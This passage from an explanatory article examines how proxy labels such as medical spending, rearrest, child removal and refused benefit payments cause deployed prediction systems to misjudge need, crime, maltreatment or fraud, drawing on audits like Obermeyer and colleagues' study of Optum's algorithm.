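# Proxy-label failures in deployed prediction systems: bias, data error or misspecified objective

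## How a prediction system gets its target

A prediction system estimates something its users do not yet know about a person or an item, so that they can decide what to do. Hospitals use such systems to choose patients for extra care, judges to weigh whether to release a defendant before trial, banks to approve loans, and video sites to recommend what to watch. Developers build most of them by supervised learning, in which they collect past cases with recorded answers and fit a statistical model to predict those answers from the other facts in the records. Often nobody has recorded what the users care about, so developers train the model on something close to it that an insurer, a police force or a web server did record. A proxy-label failure occurs when a system predicts that recorded quantity well but the people who rely on it still make bad or unfair decisions.

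### From a decision to a score

A hospital runs a care programme in which nurses phone very ill patients at home, arrange their appointments and check their medication. The programme has fewer places than the hospital has patients, so the hospital must decide whether to enrol each patient. The *true goal* of a prediction system for this decision is what the people who use the system, or live with its results, want it to track. Here that is medical need. The developers pick a *label*, the recorded quantity that they will train the model to predict, such as the cost of each patient's care over the following year. They also pick the input *features*, the facts available when the hospital has to decide: age, diagnoses, prescriptions and last year's bills.

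Training fits the model to the label by means of a *loss function*, a formula that scores the model's errors. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe it as an expression that takes large values when the model performs poorly and small values when it performs well. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, a little at a time, to bring that value down. For a label in dollars a common choice is the mean squared error:

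loss = average over past patients of (predicted spending − recorded spending)²

This formula does not include medical need. The hospital may have need in mind throughout the project, but training adjusts the model based only on the difference between its predictions and recorded spending.

The fitted model turns a new patient's features into a *score*, and the hospital sets a *cut-off* and enrols everyone above it. The cut-off is usually not part of the loss function either. Google's developer course page *Framing an ML problem* gives the example of an app that stores a video in a cache (fast storage) if the model predicts at least 30 views. If a video gets 30 views, predictions of 28 and 32 have the same loss, but the app caches the video only when the prediction is 32. A low average error is therefore weak evidence of good decisions near the cut-off, even when the label is exactly what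 the users want.

### Why the label comes from somebody's records

Google's course page *Datasets* distinguishes direct labels from proxy labels. A shop that wants to send helmet coupons to bicycle owners would ideally have a direct label, such as a "bicycle owner" column in its data. If it only has a "recently bought a bicycle" column, it can use that as a *proxy label*, a substitute that is not identical to the true goal. Some buyers give the bicycle away, but a recent purchase is a decent sign of ownership.

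Usefulness is harder to approximate with a proxy. A video site that wants to recommend useful videos has no direct record of which ones are useful, so Google considers several possible proxies. Predicting clicks on the play button favours clickbait, and predicting viewing time favours long videos over short ones. Most users never press "like", and people sometimes share a video because they dislike it. Google advises developers to accept that every proxy has faults and to choose the one with the fewest for their purpose.

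Billing, police and click records supply so many labels because organisations already keep them for other reasons; an insurer, for example, has to record the payments it makes. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes health care costs as well measured and readily available in insurance claims, whereas health has many dimensions and no single precise measure. Crime is even harder to measure. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) points out that offences nobody reports to the police never enter administrative records, so developers predict arrests instead. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives two more examples of proxies, loan default for creditworthiness and supervisors' reviews for job performance.

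The records used as targets depend on more than the outcome the system is meant to predict. A medical bill depends on how ill the patient is and whether they got to a doctor. An arrest depends on what a person did and where the police patrol.

*Problem formulation* is data scientists' term for turning a vague aim into a column of data. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the textbook example of a bank that wants creditworthy borrowers and ends up predicting the probability of a missed payment. This step can take months. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. One of the team's projects was for CarCorp (a pseudonym), which sells car dealers the details of people who want to finance a car but have poor or short credit histories. The managers wanted to improve the "quality"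 of these leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

The staff agreed that a good lead was a person whom a given dealer would finance. Dealers' past decisions could have served as the label, but few dealers shared them. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of its leads and only as ranges. Market analysis suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the team recorded "quality" as yes for scores above 500 and no for the rest. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies, since the credit score stood for the dealer's decision, which stood for the chance of finance, which stood for quality. For people with scores near 500, the models did barely better than chance, and the company halted the project.

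Matching leads to dealers would have given nearly everyone some chance of reaching one, but it would also have reproduced whatever prejudices the dealers already had. The credit-score version would have dropped everyone with a score below 500, even if dealers had financed such people before. The staff did not explicitly debate these consequences, and their choice depended far more on what data they had and the cost of buying more.

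The evidence above comes from one company, but *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same from fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. They began with the data they had and worked towards the concept, whereas textbook measurement begins with a concept and designs a test for it. They wanted a target with construct validity (the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture), but also one that was simple, predictable, portable and affordable. When a candidate failed on one of these counts, they swapped it for another or combined several outcomes into one. A team can therefore choose a label because a model predicts it easily, even if another label is closer to the true goal.

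In a 1975 essay, the management scholar Steven Kerr described the same substitution in how organisations reward people. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), includes the example of an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid but rarely when they were overpaid. New staff soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr partly blamed managers' fascination with simple, quantifiable standards. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) adapts his title to algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies.

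A proxy label can fail even if nobody reacts to it, which limits the parallel with Kerr's clerks, who changed their behaviour because of what the company counted. Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure loses its value once people make it a target, also usually applies to cases where people react to the measure.

### Two patients with the same illnesses

In an invented example, patients A and B each have four chronic conditions, and the number of conditions is the measure of need. Patient A lives near a clinic, and A's care will cost $8,000 next year. Patient B has no car and loses pay for every appointment, so B sees doctors less often, and B's care will cost $6,200. The model predicts both figures to the dollar. The hospital enrols everyone whose predicted spending exceeds $7,000, so only A gets a place.

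The model's loss on these two patients is zero, so neither extra features nor further training could improve its predictions of the label. Yet the hospital has still treated equal need unequally. The size of the gap is realistic. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients at a large US academic hospital generated $1,801 less in yearly costs than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

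Now suppose there are two groups of patients, A and B. In both groups, each further condition adds $1,800 to the yearly bill, but members of group B always cost $1,800 less than equally ill members of group A. The predictions remain exact.

| Chronic conditions | Spending in group A | Spending in group B | Who gets a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,200 | $4,400 | Neither group |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,200 | Group A only |
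| 5 | $9,800 | $8,000 | Both groups |

*Calibration* is the property that people given the same score have, on average, the same outcome, whatever group they belong to. If R is the score and Y the outcome, it requires that

E[Y | R, group A] = E[Y | R, group B]

where E stands for the average. Whether the equation holds depends on what one puts in for Y. Put in spending, and the model passes: patients with a score of $8,000 go on to cost $8,000 in either group. Put in chronic conditions, and it fails, because a score of $8,000 means four conditions in group A and five in group B. An auditor who had only the bills would find nothing wrong. Passi and Barocas make the general point that developers usually test a model on data labelled in the same way as the training data, so the test measures how well the model predicts the label and cannot reveal where the label departs from the truth.

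The problem in the table is caused by *label bias*, a systematic gap between the label and the true goal. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues contrast it with random noise. If billing clerks mistyped amounts by chance, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the errors would cancel over many similar patients, and a model trained on enough bills would still come close to the right average. But in group B every bill is low relative to need by the same amount, so ten times as many bills would only let the developers estimate the wrong quantity more precisely. Deleting group membership from the features would not be enough either, because last year's bills already reflect the appointments that group B missed. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues consider label bias present in virtually every real-world use of such algorithms. This is a judgement rather than a count, but the way developers obtain their labels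 makes it plausible.

### Three readings of the failure

Writers classify this kind of fault differently. *Bias in AI systems* treats the use of billing codes in place of disease burden as a common source of racial bias. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* counts inadequate proxies as a form of measurement bias, alongside blood-oxygen sensors whose accuracy varies with skin characteristics. Rudner and Toner discuss a résumé-screening tool that Amazon trained on its past hires, and call the fault misspecification. Each classification gives a different explanation of the case of the two patients.

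On the *bias reading*, the hospital treated group B unfairly, whether or not anyone intended it and however accurate the predictions were. On this reading, the hospital should change the label, the model or the cut-off until equally ill patients have an equal chance of a place, regardless of group.

According to the *data-error reading*, spending is a faulty measure of need that understates group B's need. The developers should therefore collect a better measure, or estimate and correct the error in the current one.

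On the *misspecification reading*, the bills are accurate and the model predicts what its developers fitted it to predict, but they chose the wrong target. They should change the objective to match the programme's purpose, which may turn out to be *predicted benefit* (how much enrolment is expected to improve a patient's health) rather than spending or need.

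## The health-care algorithm that predicted spending, audited from the inside

A real hospital ranked its patients in much the same way as in the hypothetical example of patients A and B. Companies rarely let outsiders examine the commercial algorithms they sell, so most auditors have to guess at causes from the results. Obermeyer and colleagues had the insurance data that one such algorithm used, the label its developers had chosen, each patient's score, and medical records of how ill each patient turned out to be. They could therefore measure the gap between score and need and trace its cause.

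### The programme and the patients

The hospital, a large academic centre, ran a care-management programme of the kind described above. During each enrolment period, the algorithm gave every patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th percentile, it sent primary-care doctors information from the patients' health records and insurance claims and asked them to consider enrolment.

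Ideally, a hospital would choose the patients whom the programme will help most, but that requires estimating its effect on each person. Health systems avoid this problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and forecasting need instead. The developers used total medical spending as the label for need. The algorithm predicted the next year's spending from one year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developers excluded race from the features.

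Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary-care patients whom the hospital treated between 2013 and 2015 under risk-based contracts, which pass some of the financial risk of care from insurers to hospitals. The sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black (11,929 patient-years, counting each patient once per year of data) and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race (88,080 patient-years). All had insurance, 71% commercial and the rest Medicare, the US federal programme mainly for people over 65.

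The researchers compared each score with the patient's spending and health in the year it was meant to predict. They measured spending from insurance claims, and health from diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs in the hospital's electronic records. This is the calibration test from the invented example, run once with the label (spending) and once with something closer to the true goal (health). The programme could have distorted the health comparison by improving the health of high scorers who joined it, but the researchers checked for this and ruled out a large effect.

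### Equal scores, unequal health

At the 97th percentile of scores, where automatic identification began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than White patients, who had 3.8. Black patients were also sicker at other score levels.

The number of conditions is an imperfect measure of need. It includes only diagnosed conditions, and diagnosis requires seeing a doctor, so the barriers that reduce a patient's spending can also leave an illness unrecorded. If this happened more often to Black patients, the true gap was wider than one condition. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a similar problem, in which the under-reporting of family history differed by race and an algorithm that ignored race underestimated Black participants' risk. A simple count also gives a mild condition the same weight as a severe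 one.

Laboratory results and vital signs provide a check that does not depend on how doctors code diagnoses. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that these gaps imply differences in overall mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively, extrapolating from clinical trials and long-term studies of other patients rather than counting deaths at the hospital. Blood tests require a visit, so the results still partly depend on access to care, but it would be hard to explain the gaps in all five conditions by differences in coding.

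Black patients were much sicker than White patients, with an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20. An auditor who compared only average scores or shares of places would have missed this, and the results would have suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients. Their average score was at the 52nd percentile, against the 50th for White patients, and they made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of the patients above the automatic cut-off.

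In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated two sources of the health gap by reanalyzing the synthetic dataset that the original team had published in place of its confidential records. They converted the spending score into a prediction of chronic illness and grouped patient-years by the features that best predict illness. The converted score underestimated illness for about a third of patient-years, in the sickest groups, and overestimated it for the rest. These errors offset each other, leaving no detectable average error across the whole dataset.

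Black patients were over-represented in the underestimated third, so part of the disparity came from an error that affected very sick patients of both races. But a gap between Black and White patients remained even within that third. Modenesi and colleagues used synthetic data that imitate records from the same hospital, so their analysis adds detail to the 2019 result but does not independently confirm it.

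### Why equal need produced unequal bills

When the researchers compared spending instead of health, the disparity almost vanished, because the algorithm was well calibrated for spending, the label it predicted. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Both results can hold because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than equally ill white patients. The gap fell to $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues controlled for the specific illnesses rather than their number, so differences in which illnesses people had account for roughly a third of it.

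The two groups also used different kinds of care. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. On average, they made more emergency visits a year than White patients (0.35 against 0.19) but fewer outpatient visits (4.31 against 4.94), even though they were sicker. This pattern is consistent with some patients reaching care only after their illness had become severe.

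Obermeyer and colleagues propose two causes of the spending gap. The first is access to care. Even insured patients may face obstacles like patient B's, have children to look after, or not know when to seek help. These obstacles are more common among poor people, and they reduce Black patients' spending to the extent that race and poverty are correlated.

The second channel is how the health system treats Black patients, including outright discrimination, poor communication and low trust. The researchers rely most on a trial in Oakland that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients who saw a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care. Other studies have found that doctors perceive Black patients' intelligence and pain tolerance differently, and that Black patients trust the health system less. Some researchers trace some of this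 distrust to the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis.

This evidence on causes comes from earlier research. The hospital's data show the size of the spending gap but not how much each cause contributed to it. Either cause lowers a patient's bill, which in turn lowers the patient's score.

### How the Black share rises from 17.7% to 46.5%

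The study's best-known figure is its estimate that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation, which NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary from the foundation that funded the study, describes in plain terms. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set a cut-off, here the 97th percentile, and keep the number of places above it fixed.
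2. Compare a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, by their number of active chronic conditions.
3. If the Black patient has more conditions, give that patient the White patient's place.
4. Repeat until the White and Black patients at the margin are equally ill.

One such exchange might replace a White patient who has two conditions with a Black patient who has five. The procedure raised the share of Black patients at every cut-off above the 50th percentile.

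The simulation assumes that the number of chronic conditions is the right basis for allocating places. If the programme does more for some illnesses than for others, a patient with three conditions may have a better claim to a place than one with five. The simulation also uses the conditions patients actually had during the year, which a hospital could only estimate when allocating places.

The exchanges also allow a sick Black patient below the cut-off to replace a healthier White patient above it, but do not allow a sick White patient to do the same. White patients outnumbered Black patients by about seven to one, so a hospital that chose its sickest patients would probably give many of the freed places to White patients whom the spending score had also ranked too low. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict chronic conditions, 26.7% of the patients in its top group were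 Black. The 46.5% figure is therefore better read as a measure of the disparity at the cut-off than as a forecast of what a better algorithm would do.

### What the doctors changed

The score alone did not decide enrolment. About 3% of patients scored above the automatic cut-off, but only 1.3% of the sample enrolled. Doctors could recommend patients who ranked much lower, and they knew things about their patients that insurance claims do not contain. If they had recognised the sicker Black patients whom the algorithm ranked too low, they could have corrected some of the disparity.

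Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. To find out how much choices made after the scoring affected this share, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated other ways of filling the same number of places. In the most informative simulation, they kept the actual enrolment rate within each percentile of the score but picked patients at random within it. This "race-blind" enrolment produced a group that was 18.3% Black, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.83).

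| How patients get the places | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random within each score band | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted conditions within each score band | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted spending overall | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted conditions overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

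The third row is a fairer standard for judging the doctors than the last row, because it keeps the number of places in each score band the same. Even under that constraint, choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions would have raised the Black share to 26.9% and nearly doubled the share of the hospital's chronic illness that the programme covered. The patients who actually enrolled had about as many chronic conditions in total as a random draw from the same bands.

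This does not show that the doctors judged poorly, because enrolment also depended on the patient's primary-care practice, continuous insurance cover, living outside a nursing home, and other factors the researchers could not observe. Some doctors may have looked for patients who would respond well to a nurse's help, which a count of conditions does not measure. The comparison covers the whole process from score to enrolment at one hospital, and that process left the disparity almost unchanged.

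### The manufacturer's replication and reply

The 2019 paper did not name the algorithm. Optum, a health services company owned by UnitedHealth Group, acknowledged that the software was its, according to an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat (2019). The product was Impact Pro. Obermeyer said in a talk covered by Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* (2021) that it was used for 70 million people a year, and that the manufacturer, hospitals, doctors and patients had all failed to catch the fault. The often-quoted figure of 200 million is an industry estimate for all tools of this kind.

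Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. The company then repeated the work on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. This is a total for the whole dataset, so it cannot be compared directly with the gap of one condition per patient at the 97th percentile. (A revised label, which the researchers and the company tried together, cut the total by 84%.)

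The replication makes it much less likely that the health gap was specific to one academic hospital. It is also unusually credible because the company had no incentive to find a fault in its own product. However, it covered only commercially insured people and did not test how doctors elsewhere respond to the scores.

The company was more defensive in public. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* reports that New York regulators demanded that UnitedHealth investigate. It also carries a statement in which UnitedHealth said the researchers had shown the cost model to be "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do," and added that the program used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in patients' care. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* quotes Optum as calling the researchers' conclusions, and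 the hospital's use of the model, "misleading". Optum argued that the cost model was one of many pieces of information used to choose patients, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. It also said hospitals should add their own socio-economic data.

Optum was right that the model predicted spending well, as the audit confirmed. But this accuracy does not answer the finding about health, which concerns what hospitals used the predictions for. Optum's appeal to doctors' knowledge is weaker, because the Black share of enrolment barely changed at the one hospital where anyone had measured the effect of that knowledge. Its best argument is that the hospital, not the manufacturer, had decided to identify patients automatically if they scored above a cut-off. How much this excuses Optum depends partly on whether hospitals bought the product to control spending or to find patients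 in need.

### Spending-based scores in 2025 and 2026

Predicting spending was the industry standard when the audit appeared. Obermeyer and colleagues noted that the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. Developers have since added other targets, but several organisations still sell or use spending scores to select patients for extra care.

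Optum continued to predict spending after the audit. Its February 2024 product sheet, *Analyze future risk and health care usage*, describes the Symmetry Risk Engine, the scoring software that had long been a key part of Impact Pro. The engine predicts future costs and can also estimate the probability of a hospital admission or an avoidable emergency visit. The sheet lists "identifying and prioritizing members who would benefit most from health plan programs" among the engine's common uses. Customers can choose a target closer to health than spending is, but the sheet does not recommend one for this purpose. By October 2025, Optum was also selling Symmetry models for pricing group insurance (*Group Risk Analytics*, 2025). Spending is the natural label for that job because insurers need to estimate their customers' costs to set premiums.

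Another large supplier, the actuarial firm Milliman, has removed past spending from the inputs but kept future spending as the label. According to Milliman's *Unlock superior population health insights* (2026), more than 300 health-care organisations use its risk scores. The latest version accounts for 37% of the variation in the next year's spending among commercially insured people. The firm suggests using the top 1% of scores for predicted hospital or emergency spending to guide referrals to care management. These scores do identify people who will need acute care. Of the Medicare members with the highest inpatient scores, 60% were hospitalised the following year, compared with 21% of all Medicare members.

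Milliman excludes past costs from its model's inputs because they may reflect inefficient care or socio-economic factors instead of illness. But training still weights each diagnosis by the spending that followed it. If the same diagnosis leads to less spending in one group than in another, that difference remains in the label.

Washington State uses predicted spending to help decide who is eligible for its Health Home programme, which coordinates care for people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. According to the Washington State Health Care Authority's *Transition and Phase-Out Plan* (2025), applicants must have one chronic condition and be at risk of a second. The state counts them as at risk if they score at least 1.5 on a tool called PRISM, which means it expects their medical costs next year to be at least 50% above the average for disabled people on Medicaid.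 The rule thus uses expected spending as a proxy for the risk of another illness. The programme was still running in March 2026, and eligibility still depended on a predictive risk score, according to the *Medicaid Health Home State Profile* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid.

Washington State Health Care Authority's *Steps to Calculate a Medical Expenditure Risk Score* (2022) describes how officials collect a person's claims, sort the diagnoses and prescriptions into risk categories, add a category for age and sex, and sum the weights attached to each. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses and prescriptions on file, and so tend to score lower. Access to care can therefore affect both the inputs and the label. An audit against health outcomes would be needed to establish whether this produces a racial gap in Washington, and how large it is.

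Maryland uses a different label for a similar task. *Risk Score Specifications and Codebook for The Hilltop Institute's Pre- Models* (Goetschius, Barefoot and colleagues, 2026) documents scores that help care managers rank patients by their risk of specific health events, such as an avoidable hospital visit. In January 2026 the scores covered about 1.4 million people in the state's Medicaid managed-care programme and several hundred thousand on Medicare. An avoidable hospital visit is closer to medical need than a total bill is, because a patient who missed routine care may well end up in hospital as a result. Like the hospital in the 2019 audit, the developers still assume that the people at highest risk will benefit most from help.

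National surveys show roughly how many hospitals use predictions of this general kind, but not which label the models use. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 hospitals, 65% used AI or predictive models, and 79% of those used them to find high-risk outpatients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, found that the use of models to find high-risk outpatients grew by nine percentage points between 2023 and 2024.

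More hospitals now report checking their predictive models. In 2023, 61% of hospitals with such models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) gives 82% and 74% for 2024, although these figures may include evaluations that did not use the hospital's own data. Impact Pro would have passed both kinds of test if a hospital had compared its predictions only with spending.

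## Audits where the true outcome is never recorded

Because the hospital also had blood tests, Obermeyer and colleagues could show where the spending score went wrong. Courts, child-welfare offices and benefits offices have no such check. A defendant's file does not list unsolved crimes, a county never learns of much of the abuse that happens at home, and an official can find a mistake in a claim without knowing whether the claimant meant to deceive. Auditors of these systems cannot calculate how far the label is from the true outcome. They can still examine how the label is produced, and occasionally they find a second record that was produced in a different way.

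| System | Label | True goal | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court risk scores | Rearrest | Reoffending | Whether anyone reports the crime and the police make an arrest |
| Allegheny County's child-welfare tool | Later referral, or removal from home | Maltreatment | Who reports the family, and what caseworkers and judges decide |
| UK model for benefit advances | Outcomes of past requests | Fraud | What a caseworker concludes from the claimant's evidence |

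### Rearrest in court risk scores

Many US judges see a defendant's risk score when deciding on pretrial release, and some see one at sentencing. Developers fit these scores to records of whether police rearrested defendants within a set period. The best-known tool is COMPAS, from Northpointe (now equivant). In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. Northpointe replied that Black and White defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be rearrested, a property called calibration. Both sides counted defendants as not reoffending if police did not rearrest them, so neither measured reoffending itself.

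For a defendant who commits at most one further offence, and leaving wrongful arrests aside,

P(rearrest) = P(reoffence) × P(arrest, given a reoffence)

Label bias enters through the last term. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) estimated it for violent crimes in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. Many researchers had considered arrests for these crimes the fairest to predict because the police have less discretion over them. The team used police reports from 16 US states between 2007 and 2016, keeping incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or White. Most of the roughly 3.5 million remaining incidents were simple assaults. The reports give the offender's race even when the police arrested nobody, so the researchers could calculate how often a known offence led to an arrest.

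| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

The police arrested White offenders at a higher rate for every offence, whereas earlier studies had found that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. Much of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, the police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5% of those with White offenders, which created a 20-percentage-point gap between the statewide arrest rates.

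Suppose two defendants, one in each city, both have a 40% chance of committing one simple assault. At those arrest rates, the Memphis defendant has about a 10% chance of rearrest and the Nashville defendant about 22%. A model that predicted rearrest perfectly would rate the Nashville defendant as about twice as risky, although both are equally likely to commit the assault. Fitting a separate model in each city would remove that error, but not the error from arrest rates that differ between offences. Fogliato and colleagues warn that rearrest can severely understate the risk that sex offenders will offend again, because so few rapes lead to an arrest.

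The researchers offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police departments may put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, and residents who have experienced over-policing may be less willing to help detectives. The data are not enough to determine how much each contributes. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of the offender's race changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on which crimes they included. It tended to be positive for White offenders when the victim was White, and weaker or negative when the victim was Black. Correcting the labels statistically would therefore require much more than one multiplier per group.

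These rates also cover only crimes that the police knew about, so they probably overstate the chance of arrest for all crimes. Some police forces may not have submitted every case, and the data mostly count Hispanic people as White. The study is still good evidence against the common assumptions that rearrest always exaggerates the risk that Black defendants pose relative to White defendants, and that restricting the label to violent crime makes it neutral.

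### Patrols that produce the next set of records

For offences that the police discover themselves, the label depends even more on where officers go. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite two studies that found an independent measure of the offence. One used surveys and direct observation to estimate who delivered drugs in Seattle, and found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who did so than for White people. The other used the movement of mobile phones to measure speeding. The number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after the researchers adjusted for how much people actually sped. (In such conditions, leaving the neighbourhood out of a model can improve its predictions of crime while worsening its predictions of arrest.)

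Predictive policing adds a feedback loop, because the police use past records to decide where to patrol and then record what the patrols find. Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They applied an algorithm published by the company PredPol to police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population of the city. Estimated drug use was spread across Oakland, but the recorded crimes clustered in a few poorer, largely non-White areas, and the algorithm would have sent patrols back to them. It would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents.

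Lum and Isaac then assumed that patrols would raise the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent them. As those extra records entered the data, the algorithm predicted even more crime in the same places, although nobody's behaviour had changed. More data would not correct this error, because the predictions determine which data the police collect.

This was a simulation, and PredPol objected that its software did not use drug offences or arrests. It used crimes such as burglary and car theft, which victims usually report whether or not a patrol is nearby. That weakens the feedback loop, though reporting also varies between neighbourhoods. In a 2018 analysis of a randomised trial in Los Angeles, PredPol co-founders Jeffrey Brantingham and George Mohler, with Matthew Valasek, found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between days when officers used the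 algorithm's map and days when they used one drawn by human analysts. This suggests that the algorithm did not make arrests more racially skewed than existing practice did. But the analysts also worked from police records, so the result does not show that either map matched the true pattern of crime. The Los Angeles police dropped the software in 2020, and the company, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

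### Removal from home as a label for maltreatment

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, staff on the child-abuse hotline must decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which searches the county's records on the family and produces a score from 1 to 20. The first version combined two predictions, each covering the next two years: the chance of another referral for children whose call the county did not investigate, and the chance that the county would remove the child from home for those whose call it did investigate. The county later kept only the removal prediction.

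Both labels record other people's decisions about a family. A new referral requires someone such as a neighbour, teacher or doctor to call the hotline, and families who rely on public services meet more people whose job is to report concerns. Press investigations therefore raised the question of whether such tools simply flag families who have more contact with social services (Coston, 2026, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*). Removal is a more serious event and harder to trigger with a malicious call, but caseworkers and judges decide it, so any bias in their past decisions becomes part of the label.

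Whether a child is removed also depends on the decision that the score is meant to inform. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish outcomes that a decision can change from those it cannot. An investigation may uncover grounds for removing a child who would otherwise have stayed at home, or it may bring the family help that makes removal unnecessary. The county sees only what followed the choice it made, not what would have happened to the same child under the other one.

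The developers' best evidence comes from hospital records, which are kept outside the child-welfare system. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues reported in 2020 that children with high scores were more likely than those with low scores to go to hospital with injuries. Hospitals do not consult the county's score, so the tool probably predicts more than the county's own decisions. However, injuries cover only part of what the tool is meant to predict, because neglect often leaves no injury. Children in poor housing also have more accidents, whether or not anyone mistreats them.

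Researchers led by Hao-Fei Cheng reported in 2022 that, in the tool's early years, the county would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than White children if it had followed the score alone. Staff decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. County officials told the Associated Press that the calculation was hypothetical and that staff could always override the score. The study's findings are consistent with the second point. But the smaller gap does not prove that staff identified maltreatment more accurately, since nobody knows the true rate in either group. In January 2023, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities.

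### Refused payments as a label for fraud

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for a repayable advance to cover their costs until the first regular payment. The Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning model to screen these requests since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The model estimates the probability that a request contains fraud or error. If the probability exceeds a cut-off, the department holds the payment until a caseworker has reviewed the request.

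Fraud requires intent to deceive, which claim data do not record. Coston writes that the department used any inaccuracy, deliberate or not, as its proxy. That description fits an older algorithm for Housing Benefit, a separate payment towards rent. In its pilot, the department judged that algorithm by whether claimants were receiving the wrong amount, and two-thirds of those rated high-risk were. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) argues that the algorithm performed much worse in real use and led to intrusive reviews of large numbers of people who had done nothing wrong.

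The advances model has a different label. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes the label only as "historic Advances outcome data" and withholds further detail on the grounds that it could help criminals. The department's fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a flag as correct if a caseworker then refused the payment. A claimant who was refused because they could not find the right documents could therefore count as a fraudster.

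The assessment covers April 2024 to March 2025 and compares groups on how often the model flagged their requests and how often those flags led to a refusal. A value of 1 means the group fared the same as its comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of a flag | Relative chance that a flag led to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
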